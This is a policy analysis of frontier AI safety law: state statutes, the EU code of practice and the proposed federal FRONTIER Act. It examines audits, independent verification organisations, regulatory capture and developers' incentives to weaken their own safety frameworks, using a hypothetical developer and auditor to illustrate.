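| Timing | In force since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Fines possible since August 2026 |

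The three state laws punish false statements and set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. But they let each developer choose its own danger thresholds, and they give no official the power to delay a release. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor agreed to sign the bill only with amendments that removed the ban.

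Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but the AI Act still requires a developer that refuses to assess and reduce the most serious risks from its models, and to show the Commission by other means that it does so. Signatories promise to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept and not to go ahead with a model that exceeds it. The EU system therefore has both a threshold and an official who can act, although the developer still proposes the threshold.

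The size of the fine also matters. Suppose Corvane has a turnover of $4 billion a year and earns an extra $2 million for each day it launches early. If it releases a model 30 days before the safeguards promised in its framework are ready, it gains $60 million. The maximum fine for a first violation would be $1 million in any of the three states and $120 million in the EU. Only the EU fine could deter Corvane, and only if Corvane thought it had at least a 50% chance of having to pay. A state court might count several violations instead of one, and Corvane would suffer some bad publicity, but the $60 million gain would cover 60 fines of $1 million.

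### The reward for a weaker framework

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own framework gives the company a reason to promise less. Suppose Corvane's framework contains 40 precise duties, Corvane has a 5% chance of breaking each one in a given year, and the fine is $1 million per breach. Its expected fines are $2 million a year. If it replaces those duties with five vague ones, each with a 1% chance of a provable breach, its expected fines fall to $50,000 a year and its compliance record looks better, even though the public is less protected.

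Gallagher, drawing on the Midas Project's monitoring of company policies, argues that Anthropic has already responded this way. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Gallagher, the new document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises remained in the voluntary policy, which Anthropic has since weakened. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with the framework, because the framework is so easy to follow.

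The timing fits this argument but doesn't prove Anthropic's motive, since any company's lawyers might want a short legal document separate from a longer policy that changes several times a year. But the incentive exists whatever Anthropic intended, and the state laws do little to counter it. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including danger thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. The framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, so Corvane could meet the requirement on outside assessors by writing that it considers outside assessment "where appropriate".

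Minimum requirements would remove much of the reward, because a company could not reduce its duties below them by editing its own document. To close the gaps that Corvane might use, they would need to include:

- a measurable threshold for each major danger, with the test that shows whether a model has crossed it;
- safeguards that must work before release, and before staff make extensive use of the model inside the company;
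- an outside test of those safeguards, and a deadline for answering its findings;
- approval from someone outside the company before it weakens any of these duties.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher quotes, objects that the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards, and considers SB 53's lack of detailed rules a strength. Gallagher accepts that politicians should not write the technical standards but points to financial accounting as a model. An expert nonprofit overseen by a federal regulator writes American accounting rules, and no public company writes the rules its own auditors apply. A legislature could similarly require a measurable threshold for biological weapons and let an expert body set and update it.

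Even with good minimums, Corvane would have a reason to promise nothing more. Regulators could treat extra commitments more leniently, for example by fining a company for hiding that it missed an ambitious goal but not for missing it.

### Designating auditors and requiring audits

Many recent laws mention independent verification organisations (IVOs), but most of these laws only set rules for who may use that title, without requiring companies to be audited. Such rules help a company that wants an audit choose an auditor it can trust, but they don't oblige an unwilling company to have one.

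California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, lets the state designate IVOs but doesn't require anyone to hire one or undergo an audit in order to develop or run an AI system. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for IVOs and procedures for suspending them. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Connecticut passed a pilot in May 2026 that lets the state select up to five IVOs and lets companies volunteer their systems for assessment. Virginia has commissioned a study of IVOs.

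Illinois is the first state to require audits of large frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. No developer has had to undergo one yet, but from 1 January 2028 each must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

The Illinois auditor will check whether a developer has followed the law and its own framework. Suppose the framework of Corvane, a developer, requires a filter, and its auditor, Lindmoor, finds that engineers switched it off for a month. Corvane must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general, who can sue. A late version of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly counts a developer's failure to follow its own framework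 as a violation. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the enacted fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Now suppose the filter worked as promised but Lindmoor thinks it is far too weak. Lindmoor can recommend a better one only as a way to improve compliance, and Corvane has no duty to adopt it.

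### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require audits of both compliance and adequacy. Large developers would need a yearly audit like the one in Illinois. Those with revenues above $5 billion over three years and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months on whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards were good enough.

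If Lindmoor were Corvane's IVO and found its safeguards inadequate, the process would run as follows:

1. Lindmoor sends the report to Corvane and the Commerce Department at the same time, so Corvane cannot quietly bury it.
2. Within 14 days, Corvane states in writing what it has done or intends to do.
3. Within another seven days, Lindmoor gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Corvane sends the department a summary that includes Lindmoor's opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

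Corvane would face fines of up to $1 million a day for missing these deadlines or misrepresenting something important in its summary. But it could answer on time that it intended to do nothing, and Lindmoor would then record that this was inadequate. Whether Corvane had to repair the safeguards would depend on the department's rules for when corrective action is mandatory, which the bill requires but nobody has written yet.

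The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model. If Lindmoor concluded that the chatbot posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for violations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. Corvane could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order. The time limits and the hearing protect developers from a false alarm or a hostile official.

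The nonprofit Fathom (2026) supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. An order to repair the filter within 60 days, with a daily fine if the company misses the deadline, would fill most of the wide gap between a written reply and an emergency order.

The standard for "acceptable" protection is also lenient. Under the bill, protection is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Corvane predicts benefits of $50 billion and Lindmoor estimates a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $10 billion. The model would pass, although many people would consider a 1% chance of such a disaster intolerable. Corvane also has a strong incentive to be optimistic about the benefits.

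The bill has not become law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that in September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December. By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The original text would replace state rules on frontier audits, including those in Illinois. Trahan's version would reportedly override only weaker state laws.

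### Capture one level up

Developers have a reason to influence anyone who gains power over them. A company that can't persuade its auditor to be lenient may instead try to influence the standards the auditor applies, the regulator, or the legal value of a certificate.

Standards bodies are the easiest target for capture because they need companies' expertise. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating an industry body to test advanced models. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the private authority that oversees American stockbrokers. That authority answers to a federal regulator, and an AI body without a similar overseer would be closer to Responsible Care. Corvane's engineers might sincerely recommend the tests they know best, which Corvane's models would already pass.

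SB 813 requires California's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Competitors may stop one another from writing rules that favour a single company, but they all benefit from rules that are cheap to follow. The state could limit company employees to a minority of each group and publish who proposed each requirement. It could also ask people with no ties to the companies to write the first draft, since later negotiations tend to start from that text.

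The regulator might also serve the industry. Under the US House of Representatives' bill, the official in charge of AI security could raise but not lower the computing and spending thresholds that determine which companies the law covers. Raising them makes sense as computers get cheaper, because otherwise the law would eventually cover small companies. But if better methods let developers train a dangerous model with less computing power, the official could not extend the law to it. Companies lobbying over the thresholds could therefore only gain from a change.

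The Secretary of Commerce would have the final say on emergency orders, and according to Lori Trahan's office, no other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds. A Secretary who was close to the industry or wanted to avoid slowing it down could leave the power unused. The bill offers some protection against a passive regulator. State attorneys general could receive reports and sue over broken duties, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether IVOs were still independent, but neither could issue an emergency order. Requiring the Secretary to publish reasons within a week of refusing an IVO's request would at least make inaction visible.

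Certificates can end up protecting companies from liability. Suppose Corvane faces a $100 million lawsuit and has a 20% chance of losing. If a certificate from Lindmoor would cut that chance to 10%, it is worth $10 million to Corvane, however carefully Lindmoor did the work. Corvane would then look for the IVO most likely to grant one. Connecticut's pilot moves in this direction by offering verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases. SB 813 is more cautious, making an audit that meets its standards relevant in a lawsuit over harm but not decisive. It also requires the state to publish a statement that its criteria do not endorse any AI system.

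A certificate deserves some weight in court, because a company that paid for a demanding test and fixed the problems it revealed has been more careful than one that did neither. The court should ask what the test covered. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a particular version, setting and use, so a certificate for Corvane's chatbot as an email assistant would not protect Corvane if a hospital used the chatbot to choose drug doses. The protection should also lapse if Corvane withheld information or ignored a recommendation.

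The FRONTIER Act would limit the verifier's liability instead of the developer's. If a model that Lindmoor had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue Lindmoor only for death or serious injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct. Without some protection, a small evaluator might be unable to buy insurance or might refuse the riskiest work. But the Act would also protect Lindmoor from lawsuits over carelessness, so the threat of losing its licence has to keep it diligent. The department would have to revoke the licence if models that Lindmoor had verified proved inadequately protected, unless Lindmoor had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This rule would give Lindmoor a strong reason to document the problems it finds.

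### Voluntary, mandatory and mixed systems

Voluntary systems are quick to set up and easy to change. Companies know their models best, can try methods legislators haven't thought of, and may be more candid with colleagues than with a prosecutor. But careful companies spend money on precautions that their rivals skip, and evidence from Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program, suggests that members may do no better than outsiders if those that fall short face no consequences.

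A mandatory system puts the same burden on every competitor and reaches companies that would never volunteer. This would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. Mandatory rules can go out of date, however, and a badly chosen test would bind the whole industry. With so few qualified evaluators, a broad mandate might also produce many shallow audits. Some in the industry have objected to the burden of the mandatory audits and data-sharing in an earlier draft of the federal bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

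In a mixed system, the government sets the required result and the penalties, while private organisations develop the tests. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act because this arrangement lets licensed verifiers change their methods without waiting for Congress. Nuclear power is the best precedent, since INPO's inspectors were backed by a regulator that could close a plant. In a survey cited by Kalkar and colleagues, respondents rated combinations of IVOs and other checks at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms, though these ratings reflect expectations rather than results.

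A mixed system needs a clear division of labour. If the regulator and the IVO each assume that the other will stop a dangerous launch, Corvane can go ahead with it. An IVO should be able to trigger a short automatic delay by itself, perhaps ten working days, during which the regulator must either extend the delay or publish its reasons for ending it. Corvane would lose little from a mistaken finding, and an official who let the launch go ahead would have to defend that decision in public.
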